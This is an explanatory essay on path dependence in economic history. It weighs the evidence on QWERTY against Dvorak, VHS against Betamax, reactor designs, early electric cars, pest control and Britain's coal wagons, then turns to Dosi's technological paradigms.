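David began his 1985 article with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Each letter sat on a typebar that swung up to strike the underside of the paper, so the typist could not see the print. The bars tended to clash when the typist struck keys in quick succession. If one stuck near the printing point, every later keystroke printed the same letter, and the typist found out only on lifting the carriage. Over the next six years, Sholes rearranged his original alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to reduce the clashes. His backer, James Densmore, placed the manufacturing rights with the arms maker E. Remington and Sons in 1873, and Remington's mechanics finished the layout.

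The machine cost $125 and sold badly. David estimated that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. By then, rival makers were finding ways to build typewriters without typebars. The Hammond and the Blickensderfer, two successful machines of this kind, first came with the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held the letters DHIATENSOR. Those ten letters can spell more than 70 percent of English words.

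David attributes QWERTY's victory to touch typing, in which typists memorise the positions of the keys. Touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, and its teachers used Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. Offices therefore had a reason to buy QWERTY machines, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. Few employers would pay to teach a different layout, since a typist could take the skill to another firm. Makers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, so between 1895 and 1905 the main producers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

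August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, and W. L. Dealey later designed a layout for faster typing and patented it in 1936. David wrote that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that the Dvorak layout would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. He therefore considered QWERTY the wrong standard as well as a product of history.

### Did QWERTY win by accident?

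Popular accounts often credit QWERTY's success to a typing contest held in Cincinnati in July 1888. Frank McGurrin, a court stenographer who had memorised the QWERTY keyboard, easily beat Louis Taub, who hunted for the keys on a Caligraph, a machine with a different layout. Liebowitz and Margolis rejected this story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and retold their evidence for general readers in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). Contests and demonstrations were common, and Caligraph typists did well in them. In February 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute on a Caligraph for five minutes, and his companion George McBride typed 129 a minute blindfolded. McGurrin had won a New York contest the previous August with 95.8, barely ahead of rivals who typed 95.2 and 93.8.

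These results refute the idea that one lucky contest made QWERTY dominant, but David had not relied on that idea. As Puffert points out, David thought the contest mainly advertised touch typing, which teachers then taught only for QWERTY. McBride's blindfolded performance suggests that "only" is too strong. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that makers of other keyboards could have trained typists for their customers, since most offices buying their first machine had no typists yet. But they gave no evidence that makers did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant, and Puffert leaves open who trained the early typists.

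More recent research has concentrated on where the layout came from. *On the Prehistory of QWERTY*, a 2011 article by Yasuoka and Yasuoka, traced it to machines that Sholes and others developed for telegraph workers, who had to write down Morse messages as they arrived and needed to type quickly. *How Bad Is QWERTY Really*, a review of typing research on the forum LessWrong, cites the article against the common belief that Sholes wanted to slow typists down so that the type bars would not jam. The telegraph origin is compatible with the jamming story, however, since jams would have slowed telegraph workers too.

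In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) studied about 600 letters and other documents from Densmore's papers, which also contradict the idea that Sholes wanted slow typing. In 1877 he calculated that typing 60 words a minute left a sixth of a second for each letter, and he worried about losing even part of that time. Ten years later he feared that his newest machine would fail because it was slower than the Remington and the Caligraph.

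Neil Kay, an economist at the University of Strathclyde, had already worked out how the layout prevented jams. The typebars hung in a ring, and neighbouring bars were likely to clash if the typist used them one after the other. Common pairs such as E and R could sit next to each other on the keyboard because their bars were not neighbours in the ring. With 26 letters and only about 44 bars, some letters had to hang side by side. Sholes arranged these in the sequence QAZSXDCFVGBHNJMK, in which adjacent letters rarely occur together in English.

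Kay tested how often neighbouring type bars would strike in succession if someone typed Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words. With the QWERTY layout of 1873, this would have happened 146 times, or about once every 1,000 words. With the Dvorak layout on the same machine, it would have happened 2,358 times, or about once every 60 words. With an alphabetical keyboard, it would have happened even more often.

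Kay changed his mind about what such evidence implied. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, described his results as strongly supporting David and Arthur. Two years later, his *Rerun the Tape of History and QWERTY Always Wins* argued that the layout suited the machine so well that its success was no accident. The journal Research Policy published it with replies, including one from Arthur, who thought the keyboard had become part of a proxy war over the role of government in the economy.

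Kay's test is good evidence that Sholes designed the layout with care, but weaker evidence that QWERTY would always have become the standard. Galbraith and Kay acknowledge that several other layouts would have prevented jams about as well. Swapping V and J, for instance, creates only rare letter pairs. They compared ten such swaps and found that none beat QWERTY at making the hands alternate on common letter groups, which speeds up typing. Even so, Osborne's speeds on the Caligraph show that a different layout could perform very well at the time.

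They also suggest that Sholes and Densmore kept the principle secret, citing the papers, which hardly mention the keyboard, and the 1878 patent, which shows QWERTY without claiming it. A simpler possible explanation is that the partners did not think the layout very important. When Densmore first typed on the new keyboard in 1872, he wrote that it made "but little or no difference".

The best evidence for David's explanation comes from the Hammond and Blickensderfer typewriters. Neither had typebars, so they did not need QWERTY's resistance to jamming, yet their makers began to offer the layout. The makers had little reason to do so except that typists already knew it. On the evidence so far, QWERTY was a deliberate and rather clever design that depended on history only in its spread to machines that did not need it.

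### Is QWERTY slower?

The Navy study did most to create the belief that QWERTY is much slower. Liebowitz and Margolis had trouble finding a copy and got one from a group of Dvorak enthusiasts in Vermont. Fourteen Navy typists retrained on the Dvorak layout for 83 hours, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent. Another 18 typists had further training on QWERTY, and their average speed rose 28 percent from 29 words a minute.

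The two gains are not comparable because the Navy calculated them differently. For the Dvorak group, it used the first and last test scores. For the QWERTY group, it averaged the first four tests and the last four, which raised the starting speed and lowered the final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the QWERTY gain of 28 percent would have been nearly twice as large without the averaging of the first four tests, though this is still smaller than the Dvorak group's gain. But the report does not explain how the Navy picked the typists, and it gives aptitude scores only for the Dvorak group, so the remaining gap may be due to differences between the typists.

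Dvorak also had a stake in the result. According to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, Dvorak ran the Navy experiment as a lieutenant commander while he owned the patent. His earlier studies had similar problems. One compared children learning his layout at the University of Chicago's laboratory school with pupils learning QWERTY in ordinary high schools. Such reports still reached a wide public. Time magazine reported that the Chicago children had learned twice as fast on the Dvorak keyboard.

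In 1956 Strong published a better-controlled experiment for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. Ten government typists retrained on the Dvorak layout for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speeds. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, who improved faster. Strong concluded that the government would never recover the cost of retraining and would do better to give its typists more practice on QWERTY.

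Liebowitz and Margolis called this the most compelling evidence against Dvorak. The experiment is the right test for an employer with experienced QWERTY typists, but it does not show which layout is better for a beginner. When the second phase began, the Dvorak group had practised on Dvorak for little more than 100 hours, while the others had used QWERTY for years. The experiment also had only 20 typists.

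Researchers have also compared the layouts by calculating how long each finger movement takes. In 1975, R. Kinkead used the timings of 22 typists to estimate how quickly they could have typed on other layouts. Norman and Fisher (1981), in *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, simulated a skilled typist's hands on a computer and got speeds of 56 words a minute on QWERTY and 58 on Dvorak. Dvorak puts two thirds of typed letters on the home row, where the fingers rest, and divides the work almost equally between the hands. QWERTY does worse on both counts, but its typists often use different hands for common letter pairs, which partly makes up for this.

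Researchers comparing keyboard layouts have had to work around the fact that almost everyone already knows QWERTY. In a 2014 experiment, H. Cho had 15 people type strings on QWERTY that required the same finger movements as English words on Dvorak. For "the", the string was "kjd". For comparison, they also typed strings based on a scrambled layout that roughly kept the character of QWERTY. Twelve of the 15 were faster with the Dvorak movements.

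| Study | Method | Dvorak's speed compared with QWERTY |
|---|---|---|
| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 typists after 104 hours of retraining | 2.6% faster |
| Kinkead, 1975 | Timings of letter pairs | 2.6% faster |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | Typists after 100 hours of retraining | Up to 97.6% of old speed |
| Card and Moran, 1981 | Extension of Kinkead's method | At most 11% faster |
| Norman and Fisher, 1981 | Simulated typist | 5.4% faster |
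| Cho, 2014 | Transposed words | About 5% faster |

Liebowitz and Margolis put the ergonomic estimates of Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent. Donald Norman, senior author on the simulation study, later told Puffert that QWERTY was about 10 percent less efficient than Dvorak and other alternatives. This is still far below the 20 to 40 percent that, according to David, Apple advertised in the 1980s.

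Galbraith and Kay dispute that QWERTY is slower at all. They looked at the ten most common letter pairs and the five most common groups of three, and found that the hands alternate more often on QWERTY than on Dvorak. The word "the", for example, is typed left, right, left on QWERTY, while Dvorak gives both T and H to the right hand. But these 15 letter groups are a small part of English, and Dvorak still came out ahead in the simulation, which used whole passages and allowed for alternation.

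A touch typist is therefore probably about 5 percent slower on QWERTY, though the evidence is consistent with anything from almost no difference to 10 percent. Most people are not trained touch typists, and the layout matters less to them. In a 2018 study of 168,000 volunteers, which Galbraith and Kay cite, self-taught typists were often nearly as fast as trained ones, and the largest group typed slowly and carefully.

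There is even less evidence on injury. *How Bad Is QWERTY Really* found little research comparing layouts and judged keyboard shape and the typist's posture more important.

### Would switching pay?

The retrained typists at Western Electric and Oregon State needed about 100 hours to get back to roughly their old speeds. If a typist who works 1,500 hours a year at the keyboard then became 5 percent faster, they would save about 70 hours a year and make up the training time in roughly 17 months. With a 10 percent gain, it would take about nine months.

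This calculation is biased towards Dvorak because it ignores the gains typists could make by spending the same 100 hours practising on QWERTY. Strong's experiment suggests that those gains are larger than the gains from retraining on Dvorak. In addition, an employer who pays for retraining may lose the typist before recovering the cost.

The programmer Xah Lee recorded his own keystrokes for two years and estimated that he typed for about an hour a day. A 5 percent gain would save him 18 hours a year, so he would need more than five years to recover 100 hours of retraining. Langlois goes further and argues that typing speed hardly limits people who compose their own text, because thinking of what to say takes longer than typing it. In his view, QWERTY was technically inefficient only from the invention of Dvorak's layout until the arrival of the personal computer, while office typists were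 copying other people's words.

Switching also causes inconvenience that continues after retraining. Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) describes a man who gave up on Dvorak because he would have had to install drivers on every Windows machine he used, and concludes that such recurring inconvenience explains QWERTY's survival better than the one-off effort of learning a new layout. The inconvenience varies from person to person. *How Bad Is QWERTY Really* describes its writer using another layout on a computer and QWERTY on a phone without difficulty.

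Beginners are in a different position, since they have to learn some layout anyway. But before computers, a typist who learned only Dvorak would have found few employers with a suitable machine. Time reported that Remington, Royal and Underwood had all built Dvorak typewriters but were reluctant to market them widely, because millions of typists had trained on the existing keyboard. In this situation, excess inertia, the reluctance of users to move first, could have kept a slightly better layout from being adopted.

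Switching is not worthwhile for most experienced typists, but it may be for a beginner who expects to type a lot and can choose which keyboards they use.

### Keyboards without keys

Touchscreens have no typebars to jam, and changing the layout requires only software, yet QWERTY remains the usual layout on phones. Researchers have proposed other layouts for typing with one hand. Video gamers who remap their keyboards mostly change keys such as Shift and the arrows rather than letters.

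Galbraith and Kay take this as evidence that QWERTY survives on its merits and is not path dependent. That does not follow, because phone users already know QWERTY from computers. In Norman and Fisher's experiment, 12 students selected as non-typists typed an average of 648 letters in ten minutes on QWERTY, against 388 and 373 on two alphabetical keyboards and 357 on a random one. The QWERTY test used different equipment, but the gap is large. Slight familiarity with QWERTY apparently helped these students far more than Dvorak would help an expert, according to the best estimate of Dvorak's advantage.

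A post on Digitopoly suggests that QWERTY could be close to optimal again on phones, because the keys are too small to hit accurately and the software has to predict which one the user meant. The post offers no measurements to support this conjecture. Still, older comparisons of the layouts may not apply to phones, because Dvorak's advantage depends largely on resting ten fingers on a home row, which people don't do when typing with a thumb.

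### Is there a market failure?

The QWERTY example influenced public debate outside economic history. Paul Krugman used it in a popular book to argue that people cannot trust markets in such cases, and a mid-1990s brief opposing a settlement between the US government and Microsoft cited it. Both uses require an avoidable loss, which Liebowitz and Margolis call third-degree path dependence, so showing that the keyboard is slightly slower is not enough.

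Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that if retraining repaid itself in ten days, it would repay itself at least 23 times in a year, and employers with large typing pools would hardly have ignored a return of 2,200 percent. This is a strong argument against the Navy's figure but a weaker one against an advantage of 5 percent, which an employer could easily overlook or lose when typists left.

The federal government employed many typists and could have changed all their machines at once, so it did not have to wait for other users to move first. By 1954 it was considering a change to Dvorak, but it dropped the idea after Strong's experiment. The need to coordinate with other users was therefore not the only obstacle to switching, at least for typists who already knew QWERTY.

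QWERTY could still impose a loss on people who have not yet learned to type. A child who learned a layout that was 5 percent faster and typed for an hour a day would save about 700 hours over 40 years, although much less if Langlois is right about composing. Even a small saving would add up over many millions of people. But a government that changed what schools taught would also have to bear the cost of two layouts existing side by side for decades, and none of these studies compares that cost with the gain. Puffert accepts Liebowitz and Margolis's claim that switching would cost more than it is worth, but maintains that history left people with a somewhat less efficient keyboard. Nobody has yet shown that the survival of QWERTY is a market failure.

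## Other disputed cases, from video recorders to nuclear reactors

Economists have had much the same argument about five other contests as about QWERTY, some with far more at stake than typing speed. The questions in each case are what made the leading option more attractive, how it got its lead, whether the loser was better and by how much, and whether anyone could have prevented the loss.

### VHS and Betamax

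Sony introduced its Betamax home video recorder in 1975, and JVC followed with VHS in 1976. Tapes made for one format would not play on the other's machines. In 1990 Arthur used the contest between them to illustrate increasing returns. Rental shops stocked more films in the format that more customers owned, and new buyers chose the format with more films to rent. He suggested tentatively that if Betamax had the better picture, as many people believed, the market had not made the best choice.

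The rental feedback was real, but it came too late to explain why VHS took the lead. Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, found that Betamax had 58 percent of the market from 1975 to 1977 and fell behind in 1978, whereas rental shops began to concentrate on the majority format only in the 1980s. Rental helps explain how the contest ended. Betamax sales grew every year for six years after 1978, though its share shrank. By 1984 VHS was outselling it four to one, and Betamax sales then collapsed. Without the rental shops, Betamax might have survived as a second format.

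Manufacturers and distributors had created an earlier feedback by backing VHS because they saw others backing it. Richard Rosenbloom later told Puffert that these firms expected a single format to win largely because they foresaw a market for recorded films. If so, Arthur's mechanism may have influenced firms through their expectations before there were many rental shops.

Sony handled potential allies badly. It began preparing its factory in the autumn of 1974, before it asked other companies to adopt the format, and it refused to build machines for other firms to sell under their own names. When Hitachi asked for a licence in July 1975, Sony turned it down because the design was not yet finished. JVC, a small company that needed partners, supplied finished machines to Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi, let its partners help refine the format, and recruited most of the European brands that were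 not tied to Philips.

These alliances mattered because shops sold video recorders alongside televisions. In 1976 the firms in the VHS camp sold nearly 60 percent of colour televisions in Japan, against 37 percent for the Betamax camp. In the United States the figures were 49 and 41 percent.

The VHS camp could also make more machines. JVC's parent company, Matsushita, built more capacity than all the other Japanese producers put together, and by 1978 the VHS camp had about two thirds of Japan's capacity of 191,000 machines a month. Demand was growing faster than factories could meet it, so being able to deliver was an advantage. Growth also reduced the value of Sony's head start. Japanese output passed a million machines in 1978 and doubled every year until 1981. When sales double each year, each year has about as many buyers as all earlier years combined, so the first Betamax owners soon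 became a small minority.

Playing time was the other early difference. The first Betamax recorded for one hour. VHS offered two hours from the start, and Sony matched it five months later. The American company RCA had tested 200 of its own recorders with customers in 1974 and concluded that two hours was the minimum. In February 1977 it asked Matsushita for a machine that could record a football game, which meant at least three hours. Matsushita put 70 engineers on the problem and reached four hours in two months by running the tape more slowly and narrowing the recorded tracks. JVC's staff objected that this would spoil the picture. By the end of March, Matsushita had agreed to supply RCA with about 50,000 of the machines that year.

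Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that VHS won because it gave buyers the playing time they wanted. Liebowitz later added that this advantage was permanent because a VHS cassette was larger and held more tape, so for any given playing time the tape could run faster and record a better picture. Cusumano and colleagues found instead that neither format had more than a passing advantage in features, price or picture quality, though they thought Betamax might have had a slightly better picture. On either view, viewers lost little or nothing when VHS won.

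Puffert credits Liebowitz and Margolis with refuting the claim that the worse format won, but not with showing that history played no part in the outcome. They treated the companies' planning as the opposite of path dependence, yet Sony's executives planned carefully and still could not foresee how much refusing to supply Hitachi might hurt them. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry tried and failed to broker an agreement between the two camps in 1976. The case is good evidence that feedback can turn a modest lead into a monopoly even when sponsors plan ahead, though it offers little support for lock-in to an inferior technology. The clearest losers were people who bought a Betamax and later found few films for it.

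### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both cools the core and slows down the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the usual one, or cool the core with gas or liquid metal. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. Pressurised-water reactors, the main type of light-water reactor, now lead in installed capacity and new construction.

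Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traced the success of light water reactors to short-lived circumstances. The design came from reactors built for American nuclear submarines. During the Cold War, the United States government cared more about quickly demonstrating peaceful uses of nuclear technology than about finding the most efficient design. Light water therefore got a head start in engineering experience, which made it the sensible choice for each new buyer.

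An invented example shows how such a head start can protect a design. Suppose the first light-water plant costs 100 and every doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 10 percent. After 16 plants, the next one costs about 65. A rival design that is 20 percent cheaper than light water after the same number of plants costs 80 for its first plant, so a utility buying a single plant chooses light water. The rival would become the cheaper choice with its fifth plant, but its first four would together cost about 28 more than four additional light-water plants. The savings on later plants would not cover that extra cost until the thirteenth. No single utility has a reason to pay for the first four plants, though a reactor manufacturer or a government might.

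The American government spent heavily on reactors. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20 percent of all federal research spending just after the war and about 10 percent by the early 1960s. Power reactors took around 40 percent of the Commission's research budget on average. If that share held throughout, reactors received about 8 percent of federal research money at first and 4 percent later. The government also protected the industry against liability for accidents under the Price-Anderson Act. The Department reports an estimate, which it calls highly uncertain, that up to 2005 this protection was worth at least as much as everything the Commission spent on civilian power reactors from 1954 to 1972. These figures cover reactors of all types, so they are evidence that reactors had a powerful sponsor,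 but not that it preferred light water.

Cowan's claim that the losing designs might have been better is harder to establish. It rests on scientific and engineering reasons for thinking that they would have overtaken light water if they had been developed as much. Designs that exist mainly on paper tend to look cheap because nobody has yet faced the problems that arise in building them. Liebowitz and Margolis's reply to Arthur about electric cars also applies here, since nobody can observe the results of research that never took place.

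The learning effect is also open to question. American light-water plants became much more expensive to build during the 1970s, partly because safety rules tightened, even though the industry was gaining experience with them. Experience may still have favoured light water in other ways, since a buyer could find trained operators, suppliers and a regulator who already knew the design.

The evidence from other countries fits both explanations, that gas cooling was worse or that American experience with light water had become too valuable to ignore. France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water at the end of the 1960s. Britain kept to gas cooling for longer, then opened a pressurised-water station at Sizewell in 1995.

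By 2026 the rival designs had working plants but only a small part of the market. Canada has run heavy-water reactors for decades and exported them. Russia operates two sodium-cooled reactors at Beloyarsk, the older of which dates from 1980. In December 2023 China began commercial operation of a station at Shidao Bay with two helium-cooled reactors. TerraPower, founded by Bill Gates, broke ground on a sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming in 2024. These projects are evidence that the alternatives work, but they don't show whether the alternatives would have been cheaper after 70 years of equal effort.

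The reactor case is therefore probably second-degree path dependence, a mistake that nobody could have foreseen. The sponsoring government mainly wanted speed, so its interests differed from those of future electricity customers. David's advice to keep several options open for longer fits this case well, though judging each additional design would have required building expensive plants.

### Electric, steam and petrol cars

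In 1900 only 20 percent of cars made in the United States ran on petrol, and the rest were electric or steam. Arthur notes that dozens of steam models were on sale in 1904, but by about 1910 petrol dominated the industry. The usual explanation is that electric cars were expensive and technically inferior.

Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption of electric and gasoline cars*, tested this explanation with data on more than 36,000 American passenger car models. They give more detail in a Scientific American article, *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*. Electric cars cost more than gasoline cars, but not relative to their performance. Early electric cars were small and light, and in the 1910s they had an average range of about 90 miles.

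Their statistical models of car makers' choices suggest that electricity supply was a major reason for the outcome. Makers of electric cars could sell mainly in towns because few other places had electricity. Private utilities found it unprofitable to connect households, and even in the early 1930s most households had no electricity or a substandard supply. The grid then expanded, especially after the federal government began lending money for rural lines, but car makers did not return to electric motors because their industry had committed itself to petrol by the 1910s.

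Taalbi and Nielsen then simulated a history in which electricity grids spread at a similar pace but 15 or 20 years earlier. This tipped the balance towards electric cars, especially in metropolitan areas. According to Bakker's *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (2021), electric cars might have reached 68 to 79 percent of the market with grids 20 years earlier. Taalbi and Nielsen find a divided market most plausible, with electric cars in cities and petrol cars for touring and the countryside, much as the two cotton-spinning machines long coexisted.

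The simulation has to assume that the relationships in the data would have held in a very different world. Car makers might have responded differently to an early grid, and utilities might have built lines faster where electric cars were popular, so the grid would partly have resulted from demand for the cars. Petrol cars also improved for reasons unrelated to the grid. In 1912, for example, Cadillac introduced the electric starter, which removed the need to turn a crank by hand. The database is still better evidence than a comparison of a few famous models, because it covers a large part of the industry over more than 40 years.

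The electric car case also differs from Arthur's theory because the late arrival of the grid, which tipped the market, was a large and visible condition rather than a small event in his sense. The case is still path dependent because the effects of scarce electricity outlasted the scarcity. The feedback probably came from the designs, factories and fuel supply that developed around petrol, although the simulation does not show how much each contributed.

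Taalbi and Nielsen estimate that carbon dioxide emissions from personal transport in 1940 would have been up to 75 percent lower per mile, and that drivers would have saved on running costs. Bakker estimates a 60 percent reduction per car, and the different measures may explain part of the gap. Neither estimate subtracts the cost of building the grid earlier. Few people in 1910 regarded carbon dioxide emissions as harmful, so that part of the loss was not remediable. The higher running costs come closer to a remediable loss, because drivers and manufacturers could have known about them.

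### Pesticides and neighbouring farms

Farmers can control insects by spraying chemicals or by integrated pest management, which relies partly on predatory insects to eat the harmful ones. Cowan and Gunby (1996), in *Sprayed to Death*, used the theory of competing technologies to explain why chemical control remains dominant. The feedback that favours the method already in use is mostly local. Chemicals drift into neighbouring fields and kill the predators there, and useful insects also spread from fields that rely on them. Each farmer therefore has a reason to use the same method as the neighbours. Local experience adds to this incentive, because farmers get better at whichever method their district uses.

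Suppose each farm borders six others. Spraying earns a farmer 100 a season whatever the neighbours do. Integrated control earns 108, minus 8 for every neighbour who sprays. If the whole district uses integrated control, each farmer earns 8 more than under spraying, but a farmer who switches alone earns only 60.

Under these payoffs, a group of converts in the middle of a sprayed district does not last. Most farms on its edge have at least two neighbours who spray, so they earn 92 or less and go back to spraying. This exposes the next row of farms, and the group shrinks until no converts are left. Spraying spreads easily from farm to farm, so integrated control survives only if a whole district adopts it or if a river or a wood separates the converts from their neighbours.

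The cost of organising a district rises with its size. Suppose every pair of farmers has to maintain an agreement that costs 0.5 a season. A valley with 10 farms has 45 pairs, so the agreements cost 22.5 and bring a total gain of 80. A plain with 50 farms has 1,225 pairs, so the agreements would cost about 612 for a gain of 400. In this example, private agreement is not worthwhile above 33 farms. Puffert reports the same pattern from Cowan and Gunby's study, in which the cost of persuading everyone often prevents a change where many farms lie close together.

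A public body could sometimes do this more cheaply, for example by setting one rule for a district. Chemical control also has sponsors. *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management* points out that the chemical industry sells its products as private goods and promotes them heavily, while integrated control is closer to a public good and has less commercial backing. Farmers who spray also do not pay for the harm to other people, such as polluted groundwater. That harm would be a market failure even without lock-in, like the poisoned river in David's example, so a study of lock-in has to separate it from the loss that lock-in causes.

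Lock-in to a method of pest control sometimes ends because insects become resistant to a chemical, or a new pest arrives that the usual method cannot control, and farmers have to try something else. But resistance does not always lead farmers to integrated control. Some spray more, which kills more of the pests' predators and makes the farmers more dependent on chemicals. Districts differ in crops, pests and layout, so each is to some extent a separate run of the same contest between chemical and integrated control. This makes pest control more informative than a single worldwide contest like VHS against Betamax.

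### Britain's small coal wagons

Later historians have tried to measure the cost of the small coal wagons that Veblen criticised. According to Steamindex's *Background factors*, the standard wagon carried 10 tons about 1912 and 12 tons after the First World War. Collieries and other private owners owned many of the wagons, which the railways hauled.

Van Vleck (1997), in *Delivering Coal by Road and Rail in Britain*, defended the small coal wagon. It could take a small load by rail to a station near the customer, which saved expensive delivery by road. Larger wagons might have reduced the railways' costs but raised the cost of getting coal from the station to its users, which, on this view, critics had left out.

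Scott (2001), in *Path dependence and Britain's "coal wagon problem"*, disagreed. Puffert summarises Scott's evidence that few coal users benefited from small deliveries, and that the wagons were inefficient for other reasons, including old brakes, poor lubrication and bad general condition. Scott calculated that modern, larger wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. The social rate of return would have been about 24 percent, meaning that each £100 spent on wagons and the related track and equipment would have saved the country about £24 a year. Van Vleck's estimates of the savings were smaller, mainly because Van Vleck assumed that regulation and ownership would stay the same.

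Other evidence gives Scott some support. According to Steamindex, the North Eastern Railway supplied its own coal wagons when few other railways did, and built 20-ton wagons from the early twentieth century. But those wagons carried coal for shipment and did not have to serve small merchants, so they are weak evidence on Van Vleck's argument. There is clearer evidence that private wagons were in worse condition. In 1939, 67 percent of the railway companies' wagons dated from after 1918, compared with 30 percent of the private ones. A 1949 report found that former private wagons needed to stop for repair twice as often.

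A return of 24 percent should have attracted investors, but the railways could not earn that much. Regulation required them either to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or to pay the wagons' owners high compensation. For example, if new wagons cost £100,000 and saved £24,000 a year, a railway that also had to pay £100,000 in compensation would earn only 12 percent. The compensation is a transfer from the railway to the wagon owners, so it costs the country as a whole nothing, but it can still stop the railway from investing. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone, so replacing them gradually was unattractive.

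These rules made sense in the mid-nineteenth century, when private ownership suited both the railways and the collieries, and the law protected wagon owners from railways that might exploit them. The rules and the equipment continued to reinforce each other long after those conditions had changed. This case fits David's account of interrelated equipment better than Arthur's model of successive adopters.

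Unlike the builders of early reactors, the people involved knew about the loss. The Samuel Commission, an official inquiry into the coal industry, had found advantages in both 20-ton wagons and railway ownership of wagons. A member of Parliament later asked how far the railways had moved towards either (Hansard, 1927). Change came only after the Second World War, but it came quickly once the government had nationalised the railways and the collieries.

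Puffert thinks the coal wagons weaken Liebowitz and Margolis's doubts about market failure. The case looks like their third-degree path dependence, in which the loss was avoidable. But Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the rules and the ownership of the wagons, and if that cost exceeded the benefit, Liebowitz and Margolis would not call the small wagons inefficient. Nationalisation is a poor measure of the cost, because the government had other reasons for it and a narrower law on wagons might have been enough. Of the five cases, the coal wagons are still the strongest evidence of an avoidable loss, given the social return of 24 percent and an official inquiry in favour of change.

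### The bias in famous cases

| Case | Feedback | Evidence that the winner was worse | Remediability |
|---|---|---|---|
| VHS and Betamax | Firms and film shops backed the format they expected to win | Weak, since the formats were nearly equal | Little loss to remedy |
| Light-water reactors | Engineering experience favoured the next order | Arguments about designs that never had equal development | Doubtful, given what people knew in the 1950s |
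| Petrol and electric cars | Designs, factories and fuel supply grew up around petrol | Moderate, from simulations of an earlier grid | Possible only with earlier grids, at an unknown cost |
| Chemical pest control | Spray and insects crossed field boundaries | Harm to neighbours and the public, without an agreed total | Possible in small districts, and perhaps in large ones through a public body |
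| Small coal wagons | Equipment and legal rights had to change together | Strong, with a 24 percent social return on replacement | Probable, though nobody estimated the cost of reform |

We cannot infer from these cases how often the worse option wins, because economists picked contests in which somebody thought the loser was better, not a random sample. Suppose the worse option wins 20 contests out of 1,000. If historians write about half of those 20 but only 1 percent of the other 980, they produce about 10 studies of each kind. About half of the published cases would then have inferior winners, although the true rate is 2 percent.

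Debates about lock-in tend to overlook cases in which buyers rejected flawed products or never faced a contest between standards. Companies were developing six incompatible video recorder designs in 1974, and according to Cusumano and colleagues, four of them had serious flaws and failed. Little is written about how buyers were right to reject them. The makers of compact discs and later of DVDs agreed on a common standard before launch, so buyers did not have to choose between formats. Puffert also mentions evidence from Liebowitz and Margolis that superior computer software has readily won markets. Those products deserve as much attention as the disputed ones, although Liebowitz and Margolis had a position to defend when they collected the evidence.

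A bias in the other direction is also possible. A good technology that lost very early may have left no machines, patents or supporters for historians to study. Betamax and the Dvorak keyboard had owners who promoted them and users who complained when they lost, but an idea that an engineer dropped after a week because everyone was already working on something else has no such promoters or users.

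Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the lack of proven third-degree cases creates a strong presumption against the existence of inferior outcomes that antitrust action could remedy. The number of cases alone does not support much of a presumption. If economists had examined six random contests and found no avoidable loss, the true rate could still be almost 40 percent at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. But people chose the famous cases to show that markets go wrong, so the difficulty of finding a clear example among them is stronger evidence than finding none in six random contests. On the other hand, proving a third-degree case requires an estimate of what the remedy would have cost, and historians seldom make one, which is why the case of the coal wagons remains unproven.

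## Technological paradigms and trajectories: how past choices steer invention

Studies of competition between finished products miss the ideas that engineers drop early, because those ideas never reach the market. In Arthur's model, adopters choose between two existing technologies, A and B. Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, asked why engineers develop some technologies rather than others. He argued that engineers learn from their field's past successes which problems matter and how to solve them. Earlier choices therefore influence what people invent as well as what they buy.

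### The analogy with Kuhn

Dosi borrowed the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists in a mature field share certain model achievements, from which they learn what a good problem and a good solution look like. Most of them spend their careers on "normal science", solving puzzles within the framework these achievements provide. Occasionally, after too many puzzles have gone unsolved, the field replaces the framework.

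Dosi defined a technological paradigm as a model and pattern for solving selected technological problems, based on selected principles from the natural sciences and selected material technologies. A paradigm therefore narrows both the problems engineers work on and the means they use to solve them. Engineers who work on petrol engines use the physics of combustion and the craft of shaping metal to get more motion out of fuel, and a better battery would not solve any of the problems they work on.

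A technological trajectory is the normal direction of progress within a paradigm. Engineers must trade off a product's characteristics against each other. An aircraft that carries more fuel can fly further, for instance, but needs more power to take off. Progress means improving one characteristic while giving up less of the others. In *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, Dosi and Nelson (2009) report that civilian and military aircraft followed two distinct trajectories, each with steady improvements in the trade-offs between power, take-off weight, speed and range.

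Dosi thought that paradigms have a strong exclusion effect. Engineers and their employers concentrate so much on some directions that they become almost blind to others. This differs from the excess inertia of network users, who know about the new system but hesitate to move first. Under the exclusion effect, nobody may have developed the alternative far enough for users to consider it.

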